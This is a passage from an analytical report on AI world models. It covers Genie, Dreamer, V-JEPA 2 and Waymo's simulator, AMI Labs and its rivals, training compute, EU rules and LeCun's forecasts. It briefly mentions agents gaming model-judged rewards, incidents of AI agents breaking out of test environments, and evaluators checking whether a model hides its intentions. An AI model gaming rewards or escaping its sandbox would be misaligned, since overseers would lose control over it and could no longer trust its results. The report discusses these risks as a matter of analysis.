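Bruce and colleagues also used the codes to train an agent for a game whose videos came without action labels. The agent learned which code an expert would choose, and about 200 labelled examples were enough to translate codes into real button presses. It then did as well as an agent trained with all the labels. Dreamer 4's experiment with 100 hours of labelled video later showed something similar on a larger scale.

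The method is less suited to scenes where several unpredictable things happen at once. If a dog runs across the street while the person filming turns around, a code might capture the dog, the turn or a mixture of both.

### Genie 3 and its successors

The first Genie generated about one frame a second and could refer back to only 16 frames. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced Genie 2 that December as a source of 3D environments for training and evaluating agents. Genie 3 was the first in the series to run in real time.

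| Model | Announced | How long a world lasts | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie | February 2024 | 16 frames of memory | Eight learned actions |
| Genie 2 | December 2024 | Usually 10 to 20 seconds | Keyboard and mouse |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | A few minutes | Navigation keys, and text for events |
| Genie 4 | October 2026 | One to two minutes (reports differ) | Keyboard and mouse, and text throughout |

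Genie 3 produced images at 720p, a basic high-definition resolution. Its worlds remained largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of up to one minute, or 1,440 frames. The range of actions was narrow. An agent could move around. A user could also type a "promptable world event" that changed the weather or added a character, but the agent did not necessarily perform these events itself. The narrow range is a serious restriction for the cup robot, which needs fine control of a hand to pick up a cup.

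Parker-Holder and Fruchter also report that Genie 3 could not accurately model interactions among several independent agents, reproduce real places exactly, or reliably generate legible text.

On 29 January 2026, Google released a more limited version, Project Genie, to subscribers in the United States. It capped each world at 60 seconds and left out promptable events, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google DeepMind Launches Project Genie Prototype To Create Model Worlds*. In May, Google added real locations from Street View. In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, the researchers said they were mainly interested in robotics and simulating disasters, rather than games.

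Genie 4 adds sound, more natural human movement, and editing while the simulation runs. Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced in *Genie 4 is now available* on 18 November that eligible subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan could use it.

On the available evidence, Genie 4 is a clear advance in realism and control, but it is unclear whether its worlds last any longer than Genie 3's. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move like real life* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. But Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page gives "around a minute" of continuous interaction, which is less than the few minutes it reported for Genie 3 in 2025. The doubling is probably relative to the 60-second cap in Project Genie.

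Google DeepMind also acknowledges that objects and details can drift, especially in longer sessions, after several complex edits or as the user moves around. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collects examples that viewers noticed in the launch videos. A second castle appeared as the camera moved, and a square tower became round within about ten seconds. A motorcyclist reportedly gained a helmet, although the published prompt specified that he had none. These observations are informal, but they come from footage that Google chose to show.

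### SIMA: agents practising in generated worlds

In its first test of whether agents could use Genie 3, Google DeepMind used SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in 3D virtual environments. The researchers generated a world and gave SIMA a goal, such as reaching a particular object. SIMA sent navigation actions to Genie 3, which generated the results without access to the goal. Dreamer 4's developers likewise hid the task from their video predictor, so that it would not show success when the agent's actions should have failed.

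Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe this as a compatibility test and give examples rather than success rates. The test showed that an agent can act in a generated world, but not that it learns anything useful there.

SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, is built on Gemini, Google's large language model, and roughly doubled the first SIMA's success rate on tasks in video games. After learning from human demonstrations, it can improve through its own play. One Gemini model proposes a task, another estimates how well SIMA 2 did, and the scored attempts become training data for the next version. Google DeepMind reported that this self-improvement also worked in worlds generated by Genie 3. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, described the combination as one AI playing in the mind of another, according to TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren't ready for real-world applications* (2025).

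This is good evidence that an LLM-based agent can practise in generated worlds. It doesn't show that the skills carry over to a physical robot, because SIMA 2 acts only in virtual environments, mostly by moving around and using simple game controls.

The robot experiments with Genie 4 are at an earlier stage. Google's Gemini 4 Argon can break a short request into dozens of detailed steps, which it passes to Genie 4 as captions while the simulation runs. *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm soldering two car parts together. Developers could use the resulting footage to train a robot by example.

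The captions create a problem that the SIMA test avoided. If a caption describes the arm joining the parts, Genie 4 is prompted to show them being joined, whether or not the arm's movements would join them. Such footage might help a robot learn what success looks like, but it can't show whether the plan would work, so it is a poor way to test a robot before it works on a real car.

### Driving past elephants

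The Waymo World Model, introduced in February 2026, adapts Genie 3 to a more immediate use, simulating driving. Engineers use it to generate situations too rare or dangerous to collect on the road, such as a tornado, an elephant in the street or snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo's own cars have recorded few such scenes, if any, but Genie 3 was trained on a much wider range of video.

A Waymo car also senses its surroundings with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The simulator therefore has to produce lidar readings as well as camera images. Engineers can control it in three ways:

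- Driving actions determine how the simulated car moves, so engineers can see what would have happened if it had braked instead of turning.
- The scene layout sets the roads and the positions of other road users.
- Text changes conditions such as the weather or the time of day.

The model can also turn a dashcam or phone video into a simulation. Waymo has used it while expanding to 11 US cities, but the expansion also relied on road tests and earlier simulators, so it is unclear how much the new model contributed.

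The simulator is more useful for finding faults than for proving safety. If the driving software hits a simulated elephant, engineers can check the recording for a mistake the software might repeat on a real road. If the software avoids the elephant, the result is only as reliable as the simulation, because a real elephant might move in ways the model has never generated.

### Does realistic video show an understanding of physics?

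In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, Jack Parker-Holder, who works on Genie, explains that a ball on the floor starts rolling if someone bumps into it, with no game engine in the background. Hassabis considers generating a consistent, believable world one of the best tests of how deep a world model is. On this view, a model could not produce the rolling ball, its shadow and its reflection for arbitrary scenes unless it had learned something about how motion, shadows and reflections work.

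LeCun rejected that inference in February 2024, when OpenAI released the video generator Sora with a report titled *Video generation models as world simulators*. He replied on X that many plausible videos fit any prompt, and that a generator succeeds if it produces one of them. A planner has to predict the result of a particular action. His objection applied better to Sora, which took only a prompt, than to Genie, which responds to actions. But Genie's response to an action can look realistic and still be wrong. For example, it might show a ball stopping short of a staircase when a real ball would have rolled down it.

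Saman Motamed and colleagues tested this directly in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (2025). They filmed 66 real scenes, such as falling objects and flowing liquids, twice from each of three angles. Each model saw the start of a scene and generated the next five seconds, which the researchers compared with the real footage. A score of 100% meant the generated video matched the real one as closely as the second take did.

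The best model scored below 30%. Sora scored about 10%, although its videos were the hardest to distinguish from real ones. Realism was therefore a poor guide to accuracy among those models. These models are now at least two generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how accurate Genie 4 is.

In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simple simulated shapes that moved steadily, collided or fell. The models were almost perfect on speeds and sizes within their training range but failed outside it, and larger models and more data did not help. They seemed to copy the most similar training example, matching colour first, then size, speed and shape, even though colour does not affect how the shapes move.

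Kang and colleagues also tested models on familiar objects combined in unfamiliar ways, and found that training on a greater variety of combinations reduced the share of physically abnormal videos from 67% to 10%. Few situations might be entirely new to a model trained on a large part of the world's video. That would be enough for many uses, even if the model never learned a general law.

The survey *From Generation to Simulation* uses a stricter standard, comparing 200 works on world models with the capabilities of a traditional simulator. Controllability was a main contribution in 62.5% of the works, and the physics engine in only 17%. These figures measure what researchers chose to work on, not how well their models perform. The survey concludes that today's models sample from the visual patterns in their training data and do not compute how a physical system evolves.

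They also checked 163 implementation papers and found that only 6 had a way to query the simulated world while it runs, for example to get an object's position or mass. The counts exclude Genie 2 and Genie 3, which Google DeepMind released without formal papers. Such queries matter for training because they make the reward exact. A game engine, for example, can report that a door is locked or a cup has tipped over. In a generated world, another model has to judge from the images, as the reward head does in Dreamer 4 and Gemini does for SIMA 2. An agent may then learn to get high scores from that model instead of doing the task.

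The newsletter Popular AI proposes simple tests, such as putting an object behind a wall, walking away and coming back to check that it is still there. It also notes that Google's launch examples for Genie 4 came with no reproducible physics benchmark. The examples show what Genie 4 can do, but measuring how reliably it does so would require running such tests many times and counting the failures.

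### Pixels or representations

LeCun has a second objection, which would hold even if the simulators got the physics right. He considers generating pixels a wasteful way to model the world for action, because it includes irrelevant detail like the leaves behind the cup. In 2024 he called the approach "doomed to failure".

The evidence on efficiency favours LeCun, since V-JEPA 2-AC planned far faster than the video generator Cosmos. Some evidence also suggests that predicting representations teaches a model more physics than predicting pixels. Quentin Garrido and colleagues, including LeCun, compared the two approaches in *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos* (2025). They showed each model pairs of videos, one physically possible and one impossible, and checked whether its prediction error was higher for the impossible one. The first V-JEPA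 was right 98% of the time on the standard IntPhys test, while a model that predicted pixels was close to chance. The advantage may be limited to simple scenes, since most models did poorly on the harder IntPhys 2.

Developers of generative models reply that their models don't have to predict every leaf correctly. A diffusion model generates one possible arrangement of leaves, which avoids the blurred average that earlier models produced. Most of these models, including Dreamer 4, also work with compressed codes rather than raw pixels, so they differ less from a JEPA than is often claimed. But the codes must still contain enough detail to reconstruct the image, which a JEPA's representations don't need.

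Discarding detail also has risks. H-JEPA's encoder, for example, left out the robot's arm. A generator that must redraw the whole scene is less likely to omit something that large, and if it does, people can see the omission in its predictions.

The strongest evidence for the generative approach is that large video models can do some tasks without special training. In *Video Models Are Zero-Shot Learners and Reasoners* (2025), Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the video generator Veo 3 an image and an instruction, then checked whether its video solved the problem. Given ten attempts, Veo 3 found a path through 78% of small mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released about half a year earlier. Counting the best of ten attempts is generous, but a model that had learned only surface appearance would struggle to draw a valid route at all. The rapid improvement also suggests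 it is too early to call the approach "doomed to failure."

A world model can probably produce realistic video and score well on physics puzzles without being useful to an agent. *World-in-World* (2025), a benchmark that connects video models to agents and measures whether the agents complete their tasks, found that good-looking video did not guarantee success and that precise responses to actions mattered more. Further training on records of actions and their results also helped more than switching to a better video generator.

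Whether a world model should generate images may depend on its use. A planner that compares thousands of possible movements before each step needs predictions that take little compute, and it doesn't need images. An agent that practises in advance needs experience in the same form it will get later, which means images if the agent has a camera.

### Practice worlds for language models

Agents built on LLMs take images as input, so they can practise in a generated world without any change to their design. SIMA 2 already does this. Better simulators would therefore help LLM-based agents with physical skill, their weakest area. They would also help alternatives such as Dreamer, so progress on simulators is weak evidence for either route to advanced AI.

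Language models have also become part of the simulators. In Genie 4, Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks an event into steps and checks the frames to confirm that each step has happened. Tejas Kulkarni, a research director at Google, expects more of these "hybrid world models", in which Gemini writes code and text and Genie simulates the result, according to Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026). The use of an LLM in one of the leading world simulators is hard to reconcile with the research claim, that work on LLMs is a distraction from whatever will reach human level.

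LeCun could fairly answer that if LLM-based agents have to practise in a world model to learn physical skills, then he was right that text is not enough. That supports the text-only claim but not the systems claim. An LLM-based agent trained in Genie would use the simulator to try things and see what happens, much as a coding agent uses a compiler. Once trained, it could act without a world model or a search over predicted futures.

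The systems claim would gain support if training in simulators stopped helping, for example if LLM-based robots trained in ever better simulators kept failing at ordinary chores while planners with learned world models succeeded. Neither kind of robot has been fairly tested yet, because no public result shows a robot of either kind learning skills in a Genie world and then using them in a real kitchen.

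## AMI Labs and its rivals: who would lead if world models won

LeCun founded AMI Labs to build the kind of AI that he thinks LLMs cannot become. By December 2026 it had raised $1.03 billion and published research on small models, but had no product. Several of its rivals, especially Google, develop both world models and LLMs and could profit from a breakthrough in either. Who would lead depends largely on how much computing power a mature world model needs. This also matters to regulators, because the EU's rules for the most powerful models rely on a computing threshold and on guidelines that treat language as the main sign of a general-purpose model.

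### A company built on the off-ramp claim

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years. Meta had reorganised its AI work that summer around a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which focused on LLMs. LeCun considered LLMs a dead end, and at a conference in July 2026 he still gave that as his reason for leaving, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). Fortune (2025) reported that he described his goal as "the next big revolution in AI", meaning systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan.

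AMI Labs is based in Paris and has offices in New York, Montreal and Singapore. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* describes the company as a "third path" between the American and Chinese technology giants, and reports that President Emmanuel Macron promised to do everything he could to help LeCun succeed from France. LeCun still lives in New York and teaches at New York University.

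The company announced its first funding round in March 2026. The $1.03 billion (€890 million) round was the largest seed round any European startup had raised, according to Knees and Holtermann (2026) in *The entire industry is digging the same trench*. Bezos Expeditions, Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital and HV Capital led the round, and Nvidia and Samsung also invested. The New York Times reported a valuation of $3.5 billion.

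LeCun is AMI's executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun is its chief executive. LeBrun previously ran Nabla, a French company whose software writes up doctors' consultations, and he remains its chairman and chief AI scientist. Nabla will get first access to AMI's models, which it hopes to use in medical systems that the US Food and Drug Administration could certify. Mike Rabbat, who worked on V-JEPA 2 at Meta, is in charge of world models. Other senior figures include Saining Xie, chief science officer, and Pascale Fung, chief research and innovation officer.

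AMI Labs' website lists industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare as target industries. These industries produce continuous sensor data that text describes poorly. In a chemical plant, for example, the state s would be temperatures and pressures, and the action a would be a change to the valves. Engineers have used model-predictive control in such plants since the 1970s, with models based on equations or fitted to a particular plant. AMI would replace these with a more general learned model, which makes process control a more natural first market than household robots.

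AMI Labs' website lists four aims (understanding the real world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning, and safety) and does not mention artificial general intelligence. LeCun has long objected to that term because he thinks human intelligence is specialised too, and he prefers "advanced machine intelligence". LeBrun is also wary of the label "world model", and told TechCrunch in March that within six months every company would be calling itself a world-model company to raise money.

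### What AMI has released

AMI promises open publications and open-source code, and has started to deliver both. Its researchers and their university colleagues released the H-JEPA paper and code on 5 October, according to French Tech Journal's tracker of the company's work (2026). The tracker's author suggests that, if the result holds up, planning far ahead is more an architecture problem than a data problem.

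The paper gives a reason to doubt that. A third level did not help on the block-pushing task, where the recordings were short. Zhang and colleagues report that the three-level model could use only 58% of the transitions available to a one-level model, and the four-level model only 14%, because each training clip has to fit inside a single episode. A better architecture may therefore increase the demand for long recordings of robots at work.

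Another AMI project, LpWorldModel, makes representations sparse, meaning that most of the numbers in each one are zero. French Tech Journal reports that this can make prediction simpler. Like H-JEPA, LpWorldModel is research on method, not a product. Investors do not expect AMI to have a product for sale for about five years.

LeCun's most thoroughly tested design, V-JEPA 2, belongs to Meta, which has published the code and the trained models. AMI therefore has no exclusive claim to the work that supported its case to investors.

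Other world-model companies disclose even less. Google released Genie 2 and Genie 3 without formal papers, and neither World Labs nor Decart, an Israeli startup, has published revenue figures, according to TMTPost's *李飞飞不等了* (2026), which the Chinese site labels as AI-generated. AMI explains its methods in more detail, but outsiders cannot tell from papers about small models whether the company has trained a large one, how much computing power it used or how well the model works.

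### Newcomers, and firms with both routes

A newcomer can quickly become part of a large firm, as World Labs did. Fei-Fei Li co-founded it in 2024, and it raised about $1 billion. On 28 September 2026, the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy it for $8.2 billion in shares (Oreskovic, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*, 2026). The deal closed in November (Evertiq, *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs*, 2026), and Li is now AMD's chief scientist.

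Computing power was one of the reasons. World Labs (2026) said in its announcement that it needed to scale up and get "closer to the hardware". Four weeks earlier it had introduced a model that works with text, images, video and 3D scenes. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) reports that the model improves with more training computation and that the company expects this to continue.

The table compares some of the main actors and separates newcomers from firms that would still have a leading position, or a large business, if LeCun were wrong.

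| Actor | World-model work | Language models | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | H-JEPA and related research | None announced | LeCun's team and $1.03 billion |
| World Labs, now part of AMD | Marble and Atlas, which generate 3D scenes | AMD has released small ones | AMD's chips |
| Google DeepMind | Genie 3, which Waymo adapted for its simulator, and its successor, Genie 4 | Gemini | Google's own chips, YouTube, and Waymo's cars |
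| Nvidia | Cosmos | Nemotron | Chips that most of its rivals need |
| Meta | V-JEPA 2 | Yes | Data centres, and video from its social networks |
| Tencent | HY-World, which generates 3D scenes | Hunyuan | Cloud computing and a large games business |
| Embo | Robots that practise in imagination | None announced | Dreamer 4's lead researchers, and its own robots |

Google has the strongest position on paper, since it has both kinds of model, video to train them on, chips to run them and a fleet of vehicles to use them in. Nvidia does not have to pick a winner. It develops Cosmos, works with the British driving company Wayve and, according to TMTPost, has invested in AMI, Decart and the startup Odyssey, as well as in World Labs before the sale. Amazon has signed up Decart and Odyssey as customers for its chips. Few of the well-known startups are independent of the companies that supply their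 computing power.

China has several contenders. The Stanford brief counts Alibaba and Tencent among the leaders, and Shimel (2026), in *From Words to Worlds*, says the country has a "physical-data advantage". Chinese developers publish many of their models. *SolarWM* (2026), a project to open up the data and training of video world models, lists public code and models for LingBot-World 2.0, from Ant Group's robotics company Robbyant, and cites Matrix-Game 3.5, from the Beijing company Kunlun. If a world-model breakthrough depended on published video generators, it would spread through China quickly.

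New companies keep appearing, often built around one researcher or one use. Fortune (2026) reports that Overworld builds game worlds and Causal Labs predicts the weather. Joel Jang left Nvidia's humanoid-robot project to found Dream Labs, according to Palazzolo and Hornstein in *Startup Founded by Ex-Nvidia Researcher Among New World Models Endeavors*.

If one of these newcomers made a breakthrough, a large firm could buy the company, hire its researchers or copy its published method. LeCun has suggested that Meta might be among AMI's first customers. But large firms do not always make good use of their own research, so a newcomer's best chance may be an idea that they know about but don't want to commit to. Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. Meta employed LeCun for 12 years and had V-JEPA 2 working on robot arms when it chose to concentrate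 on LLMs.

### The cost of training V-JEPA 2

The cost of a training run partly determines how easily a newcomer could keep its lead. Enough has been published about V-JEPA 2 to estimate roughly what its training cost.

Assran and colleagues calculated that training their largest encoder entirely on long, high-resolution clips would take about 60 years on a single A100, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2020. They started with shorter, lower-resolution clips instead, which cut the time by a factor of about 8.4, to roughly 7 years on one chip, or a month on 85 chips.

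An A100 can perform at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the precision developers usually use for training. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that. A year has 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, which gives:

operations = 7 × (3.16 × 10⁷) × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 2.8 × 10²²

The 40% is an assumption. The total would be 1.4 × 10²² operations at 20% and 4.1 × 10²² at 60%. Both are far below 10²⁵, the level at which the EU presumes a general-purpose model is powerful enough to pose a systemic risk. The central estimate is about 1/350 of that level.

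If an A100 costs $2 an hour to rent, the run's seven GPU-years, or about 61,000 hours, cost around $120,000, which a university group could afford. This estimate leaves out failed runs, salaries, robots and the much smaller second stage of training. At the same price, a run 350 times as large would cost about $43 million, or 4% of AMI's seed round, so AMI could afford to cross the EU threshold.

A mature system might need far more computation than V-JEPA 2, which only had to help a robot arm move cups and boxes. A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on 35 times as much video, would need about 350 times the computation. For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took roughly 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2 had four years earlier. If the training computation for world models grew by the same factor from V-JEPA 2, it would reach nearly 3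 × 10²⁶ operations.

However, developers have a reason to keep planning models small. V-JEPA 2-AC already needs 16 seconds to plan each movement, so a model ten times as large would take several minutes on the same hardware. Developers might use extra computation for planning instead of training. A robot that searches for longer can find better plans without changing its model, and that search doesn't count towards a threshold on training computation.

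### What would be scarce

If V-JEPA 2 is a good guide, computing power would not be the main bottleneck, at least for planners with narrow tasks. Generative simulators need more of it because they have to produce every frame. The sale of World Labs is evidence that even a startup with $1 billion can want more chips.

Video is plentiful, but companies may not always have equal access to it. Most of the million hours of video used to train V-JEPA 2 came from YouTube. Google owns YouTube and could make it harder for competitors to collect more videos while continuing to use them itself. Competitors could still use public collections and other video sites, which would reduce Google's advantage but not remove it.

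Opinions differ most about robot data. The Stanford brief considers records of actions and their results the scarcest input, and *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5* calls collecting enough real-world data "a combination of impossible and expensive". On this view, the firms with the most robots and vehicles would lead. But V-JEPA 2-AC needed less than 62 hours of robot recordings, while Generalist has collected half a million hours. If a small amount is enough to teach a model what a particular robot's actions do, owning a large fleet is much less of an advantage.

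World models can also produce some of the missing data. In Ctrl-World, researchers further trained a robot policy on attempts generated by a world model. TMTPost reports that the policy's success rate with unfamiliar objects and instructions rose from 38.7% to 83.4%. However, the world model had itself learned from real robot recordings.

Neither result removes the need for touch data. Video doesn't record how hard a hand squeezes a paper cup or how much a drawer resists, and a model that has never received such measurements can't reliably generate them. For delicate work, firms that can measure force on many real machines would probably keep an advantage. AMI plans to work with industrial partners, which would give it access to such measurements without building the machines itself.

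Good ideas are scarce at first but hard to keep exclusive. AMI publishes its code, and researchers carry their knowledge to new employers, as LeCun, Hafner and Jang did. The lead from a new architecture might last months, while a lead in chips or industrial data could last years. Openness helps AMI attract researchers and partners, but it also makes it easier for Google or Tencent to adopt AMI's best ideas.

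### Whether EU law would cover a model without language

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document them. If a model poses a systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A model doesn't have to use language to count as general-purpose under the Act, which defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

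The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 are narrower. Under their indicative criterion, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission takes almost the opposite view to LeCun, arguing that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives them such a wide range of abilities.

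V-JEPA 2's encoder meets neither part of the criterion, because training it took about 3 × 10²² operations and it outputs representations. Genie 3 would probably meet the second part, because it turns a text description into video. The criterion could therefore cover a simulator that makes scenes for people to explore but miss a planner that controls machines.

Under the guidelines, a model that does not meet the criterion can still count if it is general enough. One of the Act's explanatory recitals also supports a broader reading, as it suggests that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data. V-JEPA 2's largest encoder has about a billion parameters and fits that description well.

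In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations to predict the weather or a physical system falls outside the rules because its tasks are narrow. A world model of one chemical plant would resemble that example, but one that could run many kinds of robot would not.

The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The Act's criteria include the model's size, data, computation, autonomy, number of users, and types of input and output. Its examples of these types include biological sequences as well as text and images, so language is not a condition here either. But officials have to decide to designate such a model, and they would first have to notice it and establish that it is general-purpose, whereas an LLM above both computing thresholds gets their attention automatically.

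Many of AMI's models may fall outside the Act simply because its definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. California's 2025 frontier AI law would not apply to them soon either. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 3,600 times the estimate for V-JEPA 2, and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

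Even if a planner falls outside these rules, EU law on medical devices and machinery still applies to the finished product that contains it. Regulators can use that law to check a surgical robot or a factory arm, but not to examine a general model before dozens of manufacturers build it into their machines.

### Safety tests that assume a conversation

The large laboratories' safety frameworks concentrate on dangers that LLMs could create. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 covers similar risks and adds harmful manipulation and models that might undermine human control. These categories could also apply to systems that do not use language, but most of the tests for them rely on it.

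| What evaluators want to know | Usual test | Use on a planner without language |
|---|---|---|
| Does it help people make weapons? | Ask it questions, or see whether novices do better with its help | It cannot answer questions |
| Can it carry out a cyberattack? | Give it a written task and a computer | Works only if it has learned to predict and operate computers |
| Can it manipulate people? | Have it converse with them | It cannot converse |
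| Does it hide its intentions? | Read its written reasoning and compare this with its actions | There is no written reasoning, so evaluators must inspect predicted states |
| Could someone steal it? | Test the developer's security | Works without changes |

Some of these gaps are harmless, because a model that can't write can't explain how to culture a virus or talk someone into a fraud. A gap matters when a planner can do something dangerous without putting it into words. Suppose a future system runs chemical equipment, and its operator sets a numerical objective that favors output containing a toxic substance. The planner would search for valve settings that produce the substance, and a filter for suspicious text would miss this because there would be no text to check.

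Connecting the planner to a language model would let evaluators ask questions about its plans, much as Meta's researchers connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model to answer questions about videos. But the answers would come from the language model, which might give a fluent but wrong description of a plan or leave out something important. Evaluators would still need to compare the description with what the planner did.

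Planners are easier to test in another way, because an evaluator can give them thousands of goals in a simulation, record which plans they choose and compare their predictions with the results. METR also judges LLM agents by what they do, though mostly on software tasks with written instructions. Comparable tests for planners would require machines, accurate simulators and agreement about what counts as a dangerous physical skill.

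### More developers, or the same ones

If a capable planner costs about as much to train as V-JEPA 2 did, many organisations could build one. Rules aimed at a handful of companies with enormous data centres would miss most of them, and so would export controls on chips, since 85 A100s for a month is a small order. Publishing the models would make their spread harder to reverse. Safety practices would then depend heavily on the views of many individual founders. LeCun, for example, has "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments, which he calls preventable and blames on badly designed sandboxes (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

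Ownership in the field suggests a more concentrated future. AMD has bought World Labs, Nvidia has a stake in AMI, and Google could use a new architecture in Gemini's robots and Waymo's cars. If general-purpose agents need hundreds or thousands of times as much computation as V-JEPA 2, most newcomers will have to rent computing power from such firms or join them. Regulators would then be dealing with companies they already know, and a computing threshold would work again, provided the rules count a model as general-purpose even when it produces no language.

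Planners for particular machines, which need little compute, could spread widely while a few large firms train the general models. The evidence for the first outcome is stronger, because planners at V-JEPA 2's scale already exist and nobody has yet built a general agent with world models. Product-safety law suits these planners fairly well, since someone has to sell or operate each machine. The EU's current criterion works least well for the general models, but the Commission could fix much of that by adding the control of physical systems to its list of outputs.

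## How the world-model route would change timelines

If LLMs can't reach human level, the timeline for human-level AI depends on how quickly researchers can make world models work. LeCun has generally put human-level AI a decade or more away. But LLM agents could do much of the research on world models, so someone who agrees with him about the limits of LLMs could still expect human-level AI fairly soon.

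### LeCun's forecasts

In 2022, LeCun put AI below the level of a cat, according to The Decoder. He gave a forecast with a date in a May 2023 talk, which an attendee wrote up in bitdribble's *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023). Three transcripts contain the exact wording of his later forecasts: the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (March 2024), the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology* (January 2025) and Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). The table adds the forecast he made in Seoul in October 2025.

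| Date | Forecast | Falls due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | In five years, "no one in their right mind will use" LLMs (attendee's notes) | May 2028 | Not due, and no sign of it |
| March 2024 | Human-level AI will take "at least a decade and probably much more" | March 2034 at the earliest | Too early to judge |
| January 2025 | The shelf life of LLMs is "probably three to five years" | January 2028 to January 2030 | Not due |
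| January 2025 | "We're not going to get that level of AI within two years" | January 2027 | Almost certainly right |
| July 2025 | Being on a good path to human level will take "no less than five years" | July 2030 at the earliest | Too early to judge |
| October 2025 | LLMs will be obsolete within five years | October 2030 | Not due |

Only the two-year forecast can be judged now. It has a few weeks left, and no AI system can yet learn household chores the way a child does, so the forecast will come true by LeCun's standard.

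LeCun predicted in 2023 that LLMs would be finished in five years, and he said "five years" again in Seoul, which moved his date from 2028 to 2030. His forecast has also become harder to test. In Davos he added that people would stop using LLMs as the central component of an AI system, which leaves room for them as a smaller part. In July 2025 he said that something would reach human level, but that "we will not be able to call them LLMs anymore". If the leading products of 2030 still generate text token by token but also search over predicted states, LeCun and his critics could both say they were right. A clearer test would be whether most of the leading AI agents in 2030 use a separate world model to choose their actions.

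His forecasts for human-level AI have moved earlier, if at all. In March 2024 he expected it in 2034 at the earliest and probably much later. In July 2025 he said it was "possibly within the next decade", but still thought it would more likely take longer.

His more recent statements mostly don't include dates. According to the description of The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), a December podcast, he thinks the hardest problem is reaching the intelligence of a dog. If most of the difficulty comes before dog level, getting from there to human level could take little time, and people might wrongly take a robot dog's modest abilities as a sign that they had plenty of time. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that the next breakthrough would come from world models, not LLMs, according to IT之家.

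People who expect language models to lead to advanced AI have also made forecasts that can soon be checked. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in Davos that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two (Fortune, 2026). The first forecast will probably prove wrong as worded, since the best public models still fail at many long software tasks. AI has made a strong start toward the second in mathematics.

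### Other advocates of learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI will soon learn mainly from its own interactions instead of from human data. They suggest that an agent could plan with a world model that predicts the consequences of the agent's actions, including rewards. They give no year for human-level AI.

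*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), by Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, sets out twelve steps towards agents that learn continually and plan with learned models. The plan is meant to cover five to ten years, which would put its completion between 2027 and 2032. However, completing this research programme would not necessarily produce human-level AI.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is harder to place because his company is pursuing both routes. In Davos in January 2026, he gave human-level AI a 50% chance by the end of the decade and said it might need one or two more breakthroughs. He shares LeCun's premise that something is missing but gives a much earlier date, which shows that people who agree that AI needs new ideas can disagree by a decade about how long it will take to find them.

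### Published scenarios mostly vary the speed

Most of the AI scenarios that governments and forecasters have written cover how fast AI will improve and how people will use it, but not the possibility that a different technical route replaces the current one.

- The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) has four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. None is defined by a change of architecture.
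- The UK Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for 2030 around the time of the 2023 AI Safety Summit. They vary AI's capability, ownership, safety and use, along with international politics. In one, called "AI Disappoints", progress is slower than expected, but a rival to LLMs doesn't take their place.
- The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) considers it plausible that progress by 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its current pace, or speed up sharply if AI starts to accelerate AI research. It does not treat a new paradigm as a separate scenario.
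- *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, comes closest. In its story, thousands of LLM-based research agents help find a better design, which reasons in lists of numbers instead of written words. But the new design grows out of LLMs, and nobody has to wait for a rival approach to mature.

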